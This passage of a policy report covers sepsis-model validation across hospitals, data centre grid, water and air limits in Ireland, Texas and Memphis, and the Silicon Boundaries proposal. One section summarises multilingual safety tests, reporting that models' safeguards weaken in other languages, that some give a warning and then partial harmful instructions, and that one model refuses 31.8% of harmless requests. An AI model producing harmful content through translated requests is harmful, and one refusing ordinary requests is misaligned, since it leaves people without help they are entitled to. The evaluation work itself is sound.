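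In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, each of which had trained it on local data. For each system, they found the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alerts |
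|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 in all four systems, but local training didn't produce a common threshold. Michigan has to set its threshold at 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would catch fewer at Emory's threshold of 37. Oregon had a lower AUC than MetroHealth, but a larger share of its alerts were correct because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

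The table makes version 2 look slightly better than it is. It leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a basic blood test was available, because Epic advises against using the model's early scores without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. The study also didn't test whether the alerts saved lives, and it can't show how much of the improvement came from local training, because every system that used the model had trained it locally.

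In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing staff the scores. The AUC for the same patients was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. A claim that the model works equally well in two hospitals therefore means little unless both use the same definition.

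Performance also differs between departments. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026), which studied a different hospital, found that about 95% of the clinical measurements it examined were associated with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% in intensive care. Machine-learning models handled these differences better than scores based on fixed rules. A hospital-wide threshold is therefore still a compromise, although a much smaller one than a national threshold.

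### Safeguards in different languages

Developers mainly use English examples to train language models to refuse dangerous requests, so tests in English may not show how a model behaves in other languages.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a Singapore-led joint test by government AI institutes. The institutes tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts, which covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules.

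Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, including in widely used languages such as Mandarin and Japanese, but results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English. In several languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then provided some of the harmful instructions anyway. People checked the answers, which makes this test more reliable than one scored only by a machine, but most results came from a single run.

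*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a clearer difference from a smaller test, with 75 prompts per language. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave no unsafe answers in English but 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) across five other languages. The rates ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. One machine did the translation and another labelled the answers, so some of the failures may be errors in the test. The true failure rate in English may also be above zero, because a model that fails 4% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 75 prompts.

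*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested eight open models with 200 harmful requests and versions of them in up to 60 languages. Results for five of the models show that the gap between languages can go either way. The last column gives the share of harmless requests each model refused.

| Model | Unsafe answers in English | Unsafe answers after translation | Harmless requests refused |
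|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |

In English, Olmo looks as safe as GPT-OSS and much safer than Llama. After translation, it gives unsafe answers more than twice as often as Llama. A regulator therefore couldn't correct an English score by adding a standard margin for other languages. An average over many languages can also hide a few where the safeguards barely work.

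GPT-OSS is safe in most languages partly because it refuses so many requests, which makes it less useful to people with ordinary questions. Its measured rate of unnecessary refusals is 31.8%, but the true rate is probably lower because human experts agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

A translated English test can also miss local dangers. Neuwinger and colleagues replaced some details in the requests with local groups, events or institutions. Most of the models gave fewer unsafe answers to these versions than to plain translations, but one small model, Apertus-8B, gave more. Testers who know a country can find failures like these.

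### Rules that follow the use

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses depend on what a system is for, and they can apply even to a tool that only one ministry uses. For example, a system that uses a language model to rank job applicants is high-risk, but one that uses the same model to write advertisements isn't. The list of high-risk uses also includes certain systems in education, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, border control and the courts. AI in medical devices and other regulated products is also high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment.

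The law puts duties on developers of high-risk systems and on deployers, the organisations that use them. Developers must test their systems, state how accurate they are and use data suited to the places where they expect the systems to operate. Deployers must follow the instructions, give trained people the authority to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Public bodies must also assess how most listed uses would affect people's rights before starting them.

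These duties don't apply yet. The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028.

These rules depend on how the AI is used, but they don't set local limits, because a deployer in Lisbon has the same duties as one in Helsinki. A hospital could follow the instructions, keep the logs and still not know how many cases of sepsis its model misses.

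Human oversight alone doesn't solve this problem. Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that oversight works only if people understand the system and can detect its failures. A nurse who checks every alert will notice the false alarms, but she gets no alert for a septic patient the model failed to flag.

Local validation can find those missed cases. The hospital first runs the model silently, producing scores but no alerts. Staff then use medical records to identify everyone who developed sepsis, including patients with low scores, and compare the results at different thresholds. If the model is good enough, the hospital chooses a threshold, turns on the alerts and continues to monitor them. Patel and colleagues recommend a silent test as the minimum for all of Epic's prediction models. Wong and colleagues noted in 2026 that many American health systems adopt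 such tools without testing them on their own patients.

### Dividing uses into zones

In *AI Contextual Framework*, Xie (2025) proposes dividing the uses of AI into three kinds of zone. In adaptation zones, such as machine maintenance and supply chain management, organisations could use AI widely. In non-adaptation zones, such as psychotherapy and end-of-life care, AI must not replace human judgement. In hybrid zones, such as medical diagnosis and student assessment, AI may assist people but not make the decisions.

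Zoning would address whether people want a machine in a role at all, which accuracy tests don't measure. A chatbot might give good advice to dying patients and still be the wrong thing to offer them. But the strictest zone could do harm where the alternative to a machine is no help, for example in a district without a psychotherapist.

The zones are based on the type of work, not the place, so they wouldn't help with the sepsis model. It would fall in the hybrid zone at both Michigan and MetroHealth, although the two hospitals need very different thresholds. Xie wants communities to help draw the zones and adapt them to local conditions, but leaves open who would make the final decision and how to settle disputes. A more practical version would let a system move between zones as evidence accumulates. A hospital could start with a silent test and turn on the alerts only if the results were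 good enough.

### Hospitals too small to test alone

The main objection to local validation is that many hospitals can't do it. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs about 370 patients with sepsis. If 2% of its patients have sepsis, it needs more than 18,000 encounters to find that many.

The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study together had 102 cases in 11,215 encounters over five and a half months. At that rate, they would need about 20 months to reach 370 cases. Epic recommends training version 2 locally on at least 35,000 encounters, which the pair would need about 17 months to collect. If the hospitals were the same size and worked separately, each would need almost three years to collect that many encounters, and its patients or treatment methods might change in that time.

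Local validation also takes staff who can extract the records, apply a definition of sepsis and check the results. Much of this work is the same at every hospital that uses the same records system, so a group of hospitals can share it. Suppose the shared work costs $150,000 and the local checks cost $5,000 per hospital. A hospital on its own would pay $155,000, but 30 hospitals working together would pay $10,000 each.

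The Mass General Brigham study provides good evidence for pooling data across hospitals. Dutta and colleagues trained one model on about 250,000 encounters from the whole group. The two smallest hospitals couldn't have trained such a model by themselves, but it recognised sepsis about as well there (AUC 0.89) as at the large academic hospitals (0.88).

The small hospitals would still need their own alert threshold, because only 0.9% of their patients had sepsis, compared with 3.9% at the academic hospitals. They could estimate it by combining the group's results with their own sepsis rate. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases across the group and raised false alarms for 19% of patients without sepsis, so 11% of its alerts were correct. If the detection and false-alarm rates were the same at the small hospitals, only about 4% of alerts there would be correct. This estimate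 may be too pessimistic, since healthier patients probably cause fewer false alarms, but it would give a small hospital reason to check the threshold before copying it.

Hospitals can run a joint test without sharing patient records. In the 2026 study of four health systems, each was analysed separately by the same method, and the researchers combined only the results. They also published each system's figures. An average alone would have hidden Michigan's low share of correct alerts.

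Shared monitoring can then detect changes after the test. Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, reports that alerts from Epic's sepsis model jumped at 24 hospitals when the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. Counting alerts is easy because nobody has to work out who had sepsis. Hospitals can't tell from a sudden jump whether the extra alerts are correct, but they can use it to decide when to test the model again. If many hospitals see the same jump at once, the cause is probably not a fault at one of them.

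Pooling also helps with languages, since few countries can afford to build a complete set of safety tests. In the joint test of ten languages, Singapore ran the models and supplied the tools, and the other institutes checked answers in the languages they knew. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) criticises how little control this gave Kenya, whose institute labelled the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. Kenya didn't choose the models or define the measures, and the records don't show that it had a right to repeat the test. The test could reveal where a safeguard failed in Kiswahili, but Kenya had little power to add prompts about dangers that were missing from the original English set.

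## Data centres and the limits of local grids, water and air

A data centre that runs AI takes electricity from a particular grid and often water from a particular river. Some also burn gas on site. Data centres together use a small share of the world's electricity, but a few large ones can overload a regional grid or pollute a suburb.

Ireland and Texas have both restricted data centres' connections to the grid. Near Memphis, a company powers its data centre with its own gas turbines instead. Local limits can protect a place from a project it can't support, but they don't cap total demand, and they can lead companies to cause other kinds of local damage.

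### A small share of the world's electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives the total as 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) and projects about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of world demand. *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, also from the IEA, reports 17% growth that year, which implies about 415 TWh in 2024. These figures cover all types of data centre. The IEA expects consumption by AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030.

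The United States, Europe and China account for about 85% of this demand (The Star, *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030*, 2025). Data centres used about 4.7% of American electricity in 2024 (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, 2026).

Data centres used 23% of metered electricity in Ireland in 2025, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO). That is roughly 7.5 TWh, less than 2% of the electricity data centres use worldwide. The 23% figure is an estimate, because the CSO has to identify many data centres by searching for the names of known operators.

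### Why a grid can run short

A grid has to meet demand at every moment, so yearly consumption is a poor measure of whether it can supply another customer. Suppose the power stations and lines that serve a city can deliver 1,000 megawatts (MW). The city uses 600 MW on average but 950 MW on the coldest winter evenings. A new data centre needs 100 MW day and night. Over the year, the city and the data centre together would use only 70% of the electricity the grid could deliver, but on the coldest evenings the grid would be 50 MW short.

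Spare power elsewhere in the country doesn't help if the lines into the city are full. New lines and power stations are slow to build, and connecting a large data centre can take years.

Data centres are hard for a grid to absorb because they are large and their demand rises quickly. The IEA says a traditional data centre needs 10 to 25 MW, while a large AI centre can need more than 100 MW. According to A&L Goodbody's *Ireland's new Large Energy Users (LEUs) connection policy* (2026), Ireland's connection policy applies only to data centres because of their rapid growth in load, their pattern of demand and their concentration around Dublin.

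### Ireland's connection policy

In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told the companies that run the grid to offer a data centre a connection only if doing so was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The CRU said it didn't want a moratorium, but its criteria were so strict that they amounted to one, according to William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*.

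The regulator published a replacement policy on 12 December 2025. Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026) explains that the regulator had to balance security of electricity supply, the limits of the grid and Ireland's carbon targets. The policy covers only new applications, according to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025).

For data centres that can draw more than 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 MW), DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) lists three of the criteria:

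- whether the data centre can provide new dispatchable generation, meaning power that operators can turn on when they need it, on the site or nearby
- whether it provides new renewable generation equal to at least 80% of its annual demand
- where it would connect to the grid.

The first of these two criteria, the renewable requirement, limits carbon emissions over the year, while the second, dispatchable generation, protects the grid at its peak. A data centre that draws a constant 50 MW uses 438 GWh a year, so its owner would need about 350 GWh from new renewable sources. A 133 MW wind farm could supply that if it ran at an average of 30% of its capacity. But on a still winter evening the wind farm would produce almost nothing, and the data centre would still need 50 MW.

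The grid companies, EirGrid and ESB Networks, must also decide whether each site is in a constrained area, and have the final say on connections. The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) reports that the decision singles out greater Dublin because its network is under pressure. It also names Galway, Limerick, Cork and Waterford as places where demand could grow too fast. Data centres get a six-year "glide path" to meet the requirements, so the grid may have to carry some new load before all the new generation exists.

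This policy is much closer to a true local limit than the EU's rules for high-risk AI, because whether a data centre can connect depends on what the network at its site can handle. But it limits new connections, not consumption. Ireland's large energy users, a group that includes its big data centres, used 9% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to the CSO.

### The pause in Texas

In August 2026 the operator of the main Texas grid, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), was considering requests for about 474 gigawatts of new connections. This was more than five times the grid's record peak demand, and data centres accounted for about 90% of the requests, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026).

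On 3 August Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's utility commission to audit every data centre in the queue before any could go ahead. ERCOT postponed Batch Zero, its first joint study of how the large projects would affect the network. Seven weeks later Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres (National Law Review, *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting*, 2026).

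The two pauses are easy to confuse, and National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* corrects a widespread story that Texas had lifted both.

| | Grid connections | Environmental permits |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 August | 21 September |
| What stopped | Batch Zero, and approvals to switch on data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more | State permits for data centres |
| Latest known status | No public sign of an end by 28 November | The regulator was issuing permits again by 16 November |

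ERCOT had only finished collecting information on how the projects might affect communities when FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reported that the audit was complete. ERCOT's full findings are due on 10 December, and the utility commission plans to discuss them a week later. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium when she takes office in January. The pause rests on a governor's order, so she can extend or drop it without waiting for the legislature.

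The August order left out areas outside ERCOT's territory, such as El Paso, and projects that supply their own power, according to TechSpot. The permit halt in September may have covered some of the self-powered projects, since a gas plant needs an air permit, but it lasted only about two months. At least one air-pollution permit followed soon after the halt ended, for a $24 billion data centre that SpaceX plans at Starbase, on the southern tip of Texas.

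The queue also made demand look larger than it was. In September ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects (66.4 GW) in its top tier and another 158 (127.9 GW) in a second tier. It excluded 373 projects (302.2 GW) from Batch Zero. The chair of the utility commission had said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". Even so, the top tier alone would add demand equal to more than two-thirds of the record peak of just over 90 GW, so the concern about the grid was reasonable.

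Texas has attached conditions to data centre projects as well as delaying them. Abbott's June order requires data centres to pay for the electrical infrastructure they need, according to DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026). This requirement protects households from higher bills, but it doesn't prevent data centres from taking too much water.

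### The same yearly water use with different effects

In the Rio Grande Valley, campaigners against the SpaceX project claim that it and other data centres will "use up water". Figures for each data centre's yearly water use wouldn't show whether the campaigners are right, because many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water and need most of it in hot weather, when rivers may be low.

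Suppose a river carries 4,000 million litres in each of the four dry months and 40,000 million in each of the eight wet ones. Under the river-basin limits that Steffen and colleagues proposed in 2015, people could withdraw 25% of the flow in a dry month and 55% in a wet one. Farms and towns already withdraw 900 million litres in a dry month and 10,000 million in a wet one. That leaves 100 million litres for a new user in each dry month and 12,000 million in each wet one. A company wants to build one of three possible data centres, each using 1,200 million litres a year.

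| Data centre | Source | Use in a dry month (million litres) | Effect on the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady use all year | River | 100 | Exactly at the limit |
| Mostly summer cooling | River | 250 | 150 over the limit |
| Mostly summer cooling | Treated sewage that a town would otherwise pump into the sea | 250 | None |

Over the whole year, the river could spare 96,400 million litres, about 80 times what any one of these data centres needs. All three would therefore meet an annual limit, including the one that exceeds the river's limit every summer. The source of the water needs checking as carefully as the season in which it is used. If the town normally returned its treated sewage to the river, using that sewage for cooling would reduce the flow downstream.

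The Texas audit rightly requires companies to report their peak and annual water use, where the water will come from and how they will cool their computers. The cooling method also affects the grid, because air cooling saves water but generally needs more electricity on hot days.

The public may learn much less than the regulators. ERCOT plans to publish combined results, and a statewide total would hide a shortage in one river basin. It also asked the developers of more than 400 projects to let it publish their energy use, water use, noise and location. Only six had agreed by 3 December, although 95% of projects had answered the audit, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT thought companies might be worried about revealing exact locations, so it offered to list them by county instead.

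### Gas turbines on the Tennessee border

On-site power reduces demand on the grid but can worsen air pollution. The AI company xAI built its first Colossus data centre in southwest Memphis, Tennessee. Residents and environmental groups objected to its gas turbines, and the city paid for air tests on 13 and 16 June 2025. The mayor said the tests found no dangerous levels of pollution, the Memphis Flyer reported. The city called the results "definitive and reassuring", but also described them in its announcement as "only a snapshot in time", according to MLK50. Tests on two days can rule out extreme pollution only on those days, so they can't establish what people breathe over a year.

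Colossus 2, also in Memphis, gets its power from turbines about 1.5 kilometres away in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator wrote that it understood the turbines would be "mobile" and "temporary", because each would stay on a flatbed trailer. The company therefore ran them without the permits a power station needs. In March 2026 the regulator issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines with selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which removes most of the nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. But construction was late and the temporary fleet kept growing. By August the fleet had 69 turbines, only 14 of which had SCR as of late July.

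The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued over the turbines in April 2026. xAI argued that mobile turbines were exempt from permits, and the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case because Colossus 2 supports national security. On 30 October a federal judge ruled that the turbines weren't mobile sources under Mississippi's rules and let the case proceed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). The court hasn't yet decided whether to order an interim halt. The company said in August that it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a permitted power plant, but that could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026).

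### How much the turbines emit

Two research teams have estimated the fleet's nitrogen oxide emissions. Qiang and colleagues used a list of the turbines, their operating hours and typical emissions for each model. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, inferred the emissions from satellite images of the plume. Their method gave results that were too low at seven power stations with known emissions, so they multiplied the Southaven estimate by 1.78.

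| Figure | Period | Nitrogen oxides (kg an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for the 41 permanent turbines | Once built | 47 |
| Qiang and colleagues | April to July 2026 | 216 |
| Gauld and colleagues | After February 2026 | 870, give or take 165 |

The estimates differ by a factor of four. The higher one, from satellite data, implies that turbines without SCR emitted 0.93 kilograms per megawatt-hour even if they ran at full power all the time. This is twice the average in the other team's list, and that average is close to what tests found on two similar turbines elsewhere. The satellite estimate may be too high, though the turbines may also run dirtier in Southaven than they do in tests. Even the lower estimate is more than four times what the permanent plant may emit.

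Qiang and colleagues also used satellites to map where the nitrogen dioxide went. Between April and July, the amount in the air column within 5 kilometres of the turbines was about 50% higher than in the two previous years. None of 656 urban locations in the United States had a more unusual increase. About 116,000 people live in the hot spot, two-thirds of them in Tennessee. Three-quarters of the residents are Black, and 27% live below the poverty line.

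A satellite measures all the nitrogen dioxide between the ground and the top of the lower atmosphere, so the map doesn't show whether the air at street level breaches a legal standard. This is hard to check because the hot spot has no official monitor for the gas, and the nearest recently active one is 25 kilometres away.

Qiang and colleagues use the lower emission estimate to calculate that fine particles formed from the turbine fleet's nitrogen oxides cause about 4.4 early deaths a year. The figure rises to 8.5 with a more recent estimate of how deadly fine particles are. Neither figure covers ozone, childhood asthma or particles emitted directly by the turbines. About 82% of the deaths occur outside Mississippi, which allowed the turbines.

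This helps explain why a local regulator might not require better equipment. Over 30 years, SCR on a new turbine would prevent damage worth about one and a half times its cost. If Mississippi's share of that benefit matches its 18% share of the deaths, the state gains less than 30 cents for every dollar spent. Tall chimneys on coal-fired power stations created the same problem by carrying pollution into other states. The benefits also fall below the cost if the regulator counts only the months a turbine spends at one site. The researchers therefore propose emission standards that stay with a turbine wherever it goes.

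### Where refused projects go

A local authority can refuse a data centre, delay it or impose conditions, as Ireland and Texas have done, but it cannot control how many companies build in the next country or state. While Ireland was restricting grid connections, data centres' electricity demand kept growing worldwide.

That doesn't prove that Irish projects moved. To prove it, researchers would have to trace refused applications to new sites and show that the companies wouldn't have built there anyway. The evidence from Ireland, Texas and Memphis doesn't establish this. Counting the projects that dropped out of a queue would exaggerate the effect, because many of the 373 that ERCOT excluded may never have been serious.

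There is better evidence of a move from the grid to private gas plants. Qiang and colleagues report that some American developers generate their own power to avoid the long wait for a grid connection. The gas-fired capacity in development for direct supply to data centres nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 189 GW. Almost half of the proposed equipment was of types that pollute more per unit of electricity than an efficient gas power station. A limit on connections can therefore relieve the grid but worsen the air near data centres. Authorities could prevent this by holding on-site turbines, from the day they start running, to the same emission limits as permanent power stations.

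### What a global compute limit would change

The training-compute thresholds in European and American law wouldn't affect any of these places directly, because they don't limit the total computing power used for AI. A cap on that total would slow the growth in demand for new sites, which would give grid companies more time to build. It would also reduce carbon dioxide emissions, though the Silicon Boundaries proposal estimates that AI's effect on global warming is small.

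The cap wouldn't determine where companies put their computers. Colossus 2 needs nearly 1 GW. If it ran at that level all year, it would use less than 9 TWh, under 2% of what data centres used worldwide in 2025. A cap that held world consumption at the 2025 level could therefore leave Colossus 2 running at full power, with the same turbines. A cap on AI computing also wouldn't restrict data centres that do other work, and these draw on the Irish grid too.

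Pollution controls on the local turbines matter far more to people near Southaven than a global cap on computing would. If a cap cut computing by 10% everywhere, emissions from the turbines would fall by about 10%. Qiang and colleagues estimate that fitting selective catalytic reduction (SCR) to every turbine would cut their nitrogen oxide emissions by about 90% without reducing computing.

A world cap would still limit the global total, which no local authority can do. If Dublin refused a data centre, the company could build it elsewhere only if it fit within that total. But the cap alone wouldn't stop the company from choosing a town with a weaker grid, a drier river or a regulator that treats the data centre's turbines as temporary.

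## Silicon Boundaries, a proposal for society-wide limits on AI

*Silicon Boundaries* (Thomä and Caldecott, March 2026) proposes limits on what AI and related technologies may do to a whole society. Jakob Thomä is research director of Theia Finance Labs in Berlin, and Ben Caldecott directs the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group at the University of Oxford. They borrowed the idea from the planetary boundaries, but most of their limits concern social conditions such as trust, employment and mental health.

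A global cap on computing power can't protect a town from a nearby data centre. A society-wide limit might be better suited to loneliness and political distrust, which can spread through a whole population. So far, however, Silicon Boundaries lists things to monitor without setting numerical limits, and computing power would be a poor basis for limits on most of them.

### What counts as a boundary

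Thomä and Caldecott define a Silicon Boundary as the point where AI and related technologies, such as social media, start to destabilise society more than their benefits can justify. Crossing one could cause abrupt and sometimes irreversible change. They sort the boundaries into nine categories.

| Category | One of the harms it covers |
|---|---|
| Information integrity and shared reality | AI agents that pose as people |
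| Social cohesion and connectedness | Screens that replace time with other people |
| Political stability | Automated propaganda |
| Economic participation and distributional stability | Workers whose skills lose their value |
| Physical and mental health | Compulsive use |
| Safety, security and the state's monopoly on violence | Cyberattacks that use AI |
| Financial stability and capital misallocation | Too much investment in computing |
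| Rights, consent and human dignity | Mass surveillance |
| Environmental sustainability | Data centres' use of energy and water |

The March report mentions over thirty individual boundaries in these categories. Version 0.1 of the framework has 45, according to the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries* page. Some overlap. For example, harm to young people's minds comes under both social cohesion and health, so a count of crossed boundaries could include it twice.

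The planetary scientists set their boundaries below the level where they expected serious harm. Thomä and Caldecott's definition has no such margin. They write that nobody knows at what level the total costs of digital technology exceed its benefits. But a society that stopped at that level would already have gone too far. If, for example, each unit of AI use brings 10 units of benefit and the total harm equals the square of the use, net benefit peaks at 5 units of use and falls to zero at 10.

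| AI use | Benefit | Harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 8 | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Society does best at 5, and beyond that each unit does more harm than good. At 10, the break-even point, society has lost everything it gained. If there were a tipping point at 7, society would pass it before reaching a boundary set at 10.

The safe range also has a lower edge. In *What do investors believe about AI?*, Caldecott (2026) explains that if society uses too little AI, it misses out on benefits and investors lose money on unused capacity. Where the two edges lie depends partly on values. Caldecott lists fifteen questions on which reasonable investors might disagree, including whether progress should slow down and who should pay when AI displaces workers.

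### The comparison with a carbon budget

The financial side of the proposal comes from the idea of a "carbon bubble". The think tank Carbon Tracker compared the world's fossil fuel reserves with a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people could emit while keeping warming to 2°C. The chart Thomä and Caldecott reproduce puts this budget at 886 billion tonnes for 2000 to 2050, of which 565 billion remained for 2011 onwards. Burning all the reserves would emit far more, so energy companies owned fuel they could never sell if governments kept to the budget. Thomä and Caldecott suggest that technology companies may likewise be planning more computing power than society can absorb, a risk they call the Silicon Bubble.

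Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time, so the 321 billion tonnes that people emitted before 2011 still count against the carbon budget. Computing may have lasting effects, such as the closure of a local newspaper, but last year's calculations don't use up part of a fixed allowance. A limit on computing would therefore have to be a yearly rate.

Thomä and Caldecott acknowledge that the link between computing and harm is much less linear than for carbon. The harm also depends on what people use the computing for, who controls it, what alternatives they have and how society responds. They suggest that limiting computing for personal consumption may be desirable even while its use in health care expands. But the same data centre, and often the same model, can serve both purposes, so someone would have to sort the computing by purpose.

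The same amount of computing also does more each year. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) found that the smallest model able to score above 60% on a widely used test of knowledge halved in size about every 3.3 months between April 2022 and April 2024, although they had data on only five models. If the computing needed for an answer is proportional to the size of the model, a fixed amount of computing would provide about 12 times as many answers after a year at that rate. A constant cap on computing could therefore still allow use to grow rapidly.

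### Three measures without numbers

Thomä and Caldecott's diagram of the analogy gives 1.5°C as the climate limit. For AI, it lists computing power, screen time and the spread of digital services as possible measures, with question marks in place of limits. In November 2026 the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group was still defining workable thresholds, and there is no sign of a later version with numbers.

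In May 2026, the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group wrote on its *Silicon Boundaries* page about how much "compute" society could absorb. By November, it had changed "compute" to "AI". The new wording is better because computing power closely tracks only a few of the harms in the nine categories, mainly electricity use and the money at risk in data centres.

Screen time is more closely related to social cohesion, but an hour-long video call with a grandparent counts the same as an hour of scrolling alone. Like a count of direct users, it also misses people such as job applicants whom an employer's software rejects.

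The share of people or organisations that use a digital service is a reasonable measure of dependence on it. It could show how many hospitals would be in trouble if one model failed. But once nearly everyone uses the service, the share can hardly rise, even if people use it for five times as long.

### From computing power to loneliness

To estimate how computing power affects social cohesion, a researcher has to know how many hours of use the computing provides and how each hour changes the time people spend together. The following hypothetical services each use 100 units of computing.

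| Service | Hours of use per unit of computing | Change in time with others per hour of use | Total change (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot for teenagers | 10 | −0.3 hours | −300 |
| Translation at a community centre | 10 | +0.2 hours | +200 |
| Feed of AI-generated videos | 1 | −0.5 hours | −50 |
| Search for new drugs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A cap that halved all four would cut the overall loss from 150 hours to 75, but newcomers at the community centre would have 100 fewer hours of company. If a company could choose what to cut, it might start with the videos, because an hour of video takes ten times as much computing as an hour with the chatbot. It would then keep the chatbot, which does six times as much damage with the same amount of computing.

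The effect of a single service can also differ between people. A teenager may talk to a chatbot instead of meeting friends, while a housebound widower may talk to it instead of watching television alone. Some coefficients in the formula for many sources and many places are therefore negative, meaning that more load reduces the harm, as with nitrogen oxides in some American cities. A general cap on computing cannot restrict the teenager's use without also restricting the widower's.

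Thomä and Caldecott cite a finding that loneliness raises the risk of death by 26%, and warn that a tipping point could harm health as much as if most of the population became chain smokers. The 26% figure does not measure how much loneliness AI causes.

Suppose that 20% of a country's people are lonely and that 10 in every 1,000 of those who are not lonely die each year. If AI raised the lonely share to 25%, and loneliness causes the higher death rate among lonely people, the country's death rate would rise from 10.52 to 10.65 per 1,000. In a country of 50 million people, that is about 6,500 more deaths a year. This would be a serious harm, but the comparison with smoking holds only if most people become lonely, and Thomä and Caldecott give no evidence that AI is likely to cause that.

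### A small effect on the climate

Thomä and Caldecott estimate that digital services will add less than 0.1°C to global warming. They also say that local pollution, water use and electricity costs may be significant and may grow as AI does.

They don't show how they reached the figure, but a rough check supports it. If data centres used 950 TWh of electricity a year (the International Energy Agency's projection for 2030) for 25 years, and each kilowatt-hour released 0.45 kilograms of carbon dioxide, they would emit about 11 billion tonnes. A trillion tonnes causes roughly 0.45°C of warming, so the data centres would add about 0.005°C.

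This check leaves out chip and device manufacturing, and any extra economic activity that AI causes. O'Neill and colleagues worry most about the extra activity. They argue that if AI leads to explosive economic growth, the additional production will swamp any savings from more efficient technology.

### Whether a moving boundary can bind anyone

Thomä and Caldecott accept that the evidence for their boundaries is less settled than the physics behind climate limits, and that the boundaries differ between societies. They also expect the boundaries to move. In the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's announcement of the proposal, *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), they explain that stronger regulation, better digital literacy and robust institutions move the boundaries further away, and that they come closer when institutions weaken or companies design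 products to exploit people's vulnerabilities.

For example, a government might set a limit of 10,000 teenagers harmed by companion chatbots each year. If 1% of users are harmed, the boundary is 1 million users. Age checks and time limits that halve the rate would raise the boundary to 2 million. If schools instead dismissed their counsellors and the rate doubled, the boundary would fall to 500,000, and a country with 800,000 users would cross it without any increase in users.

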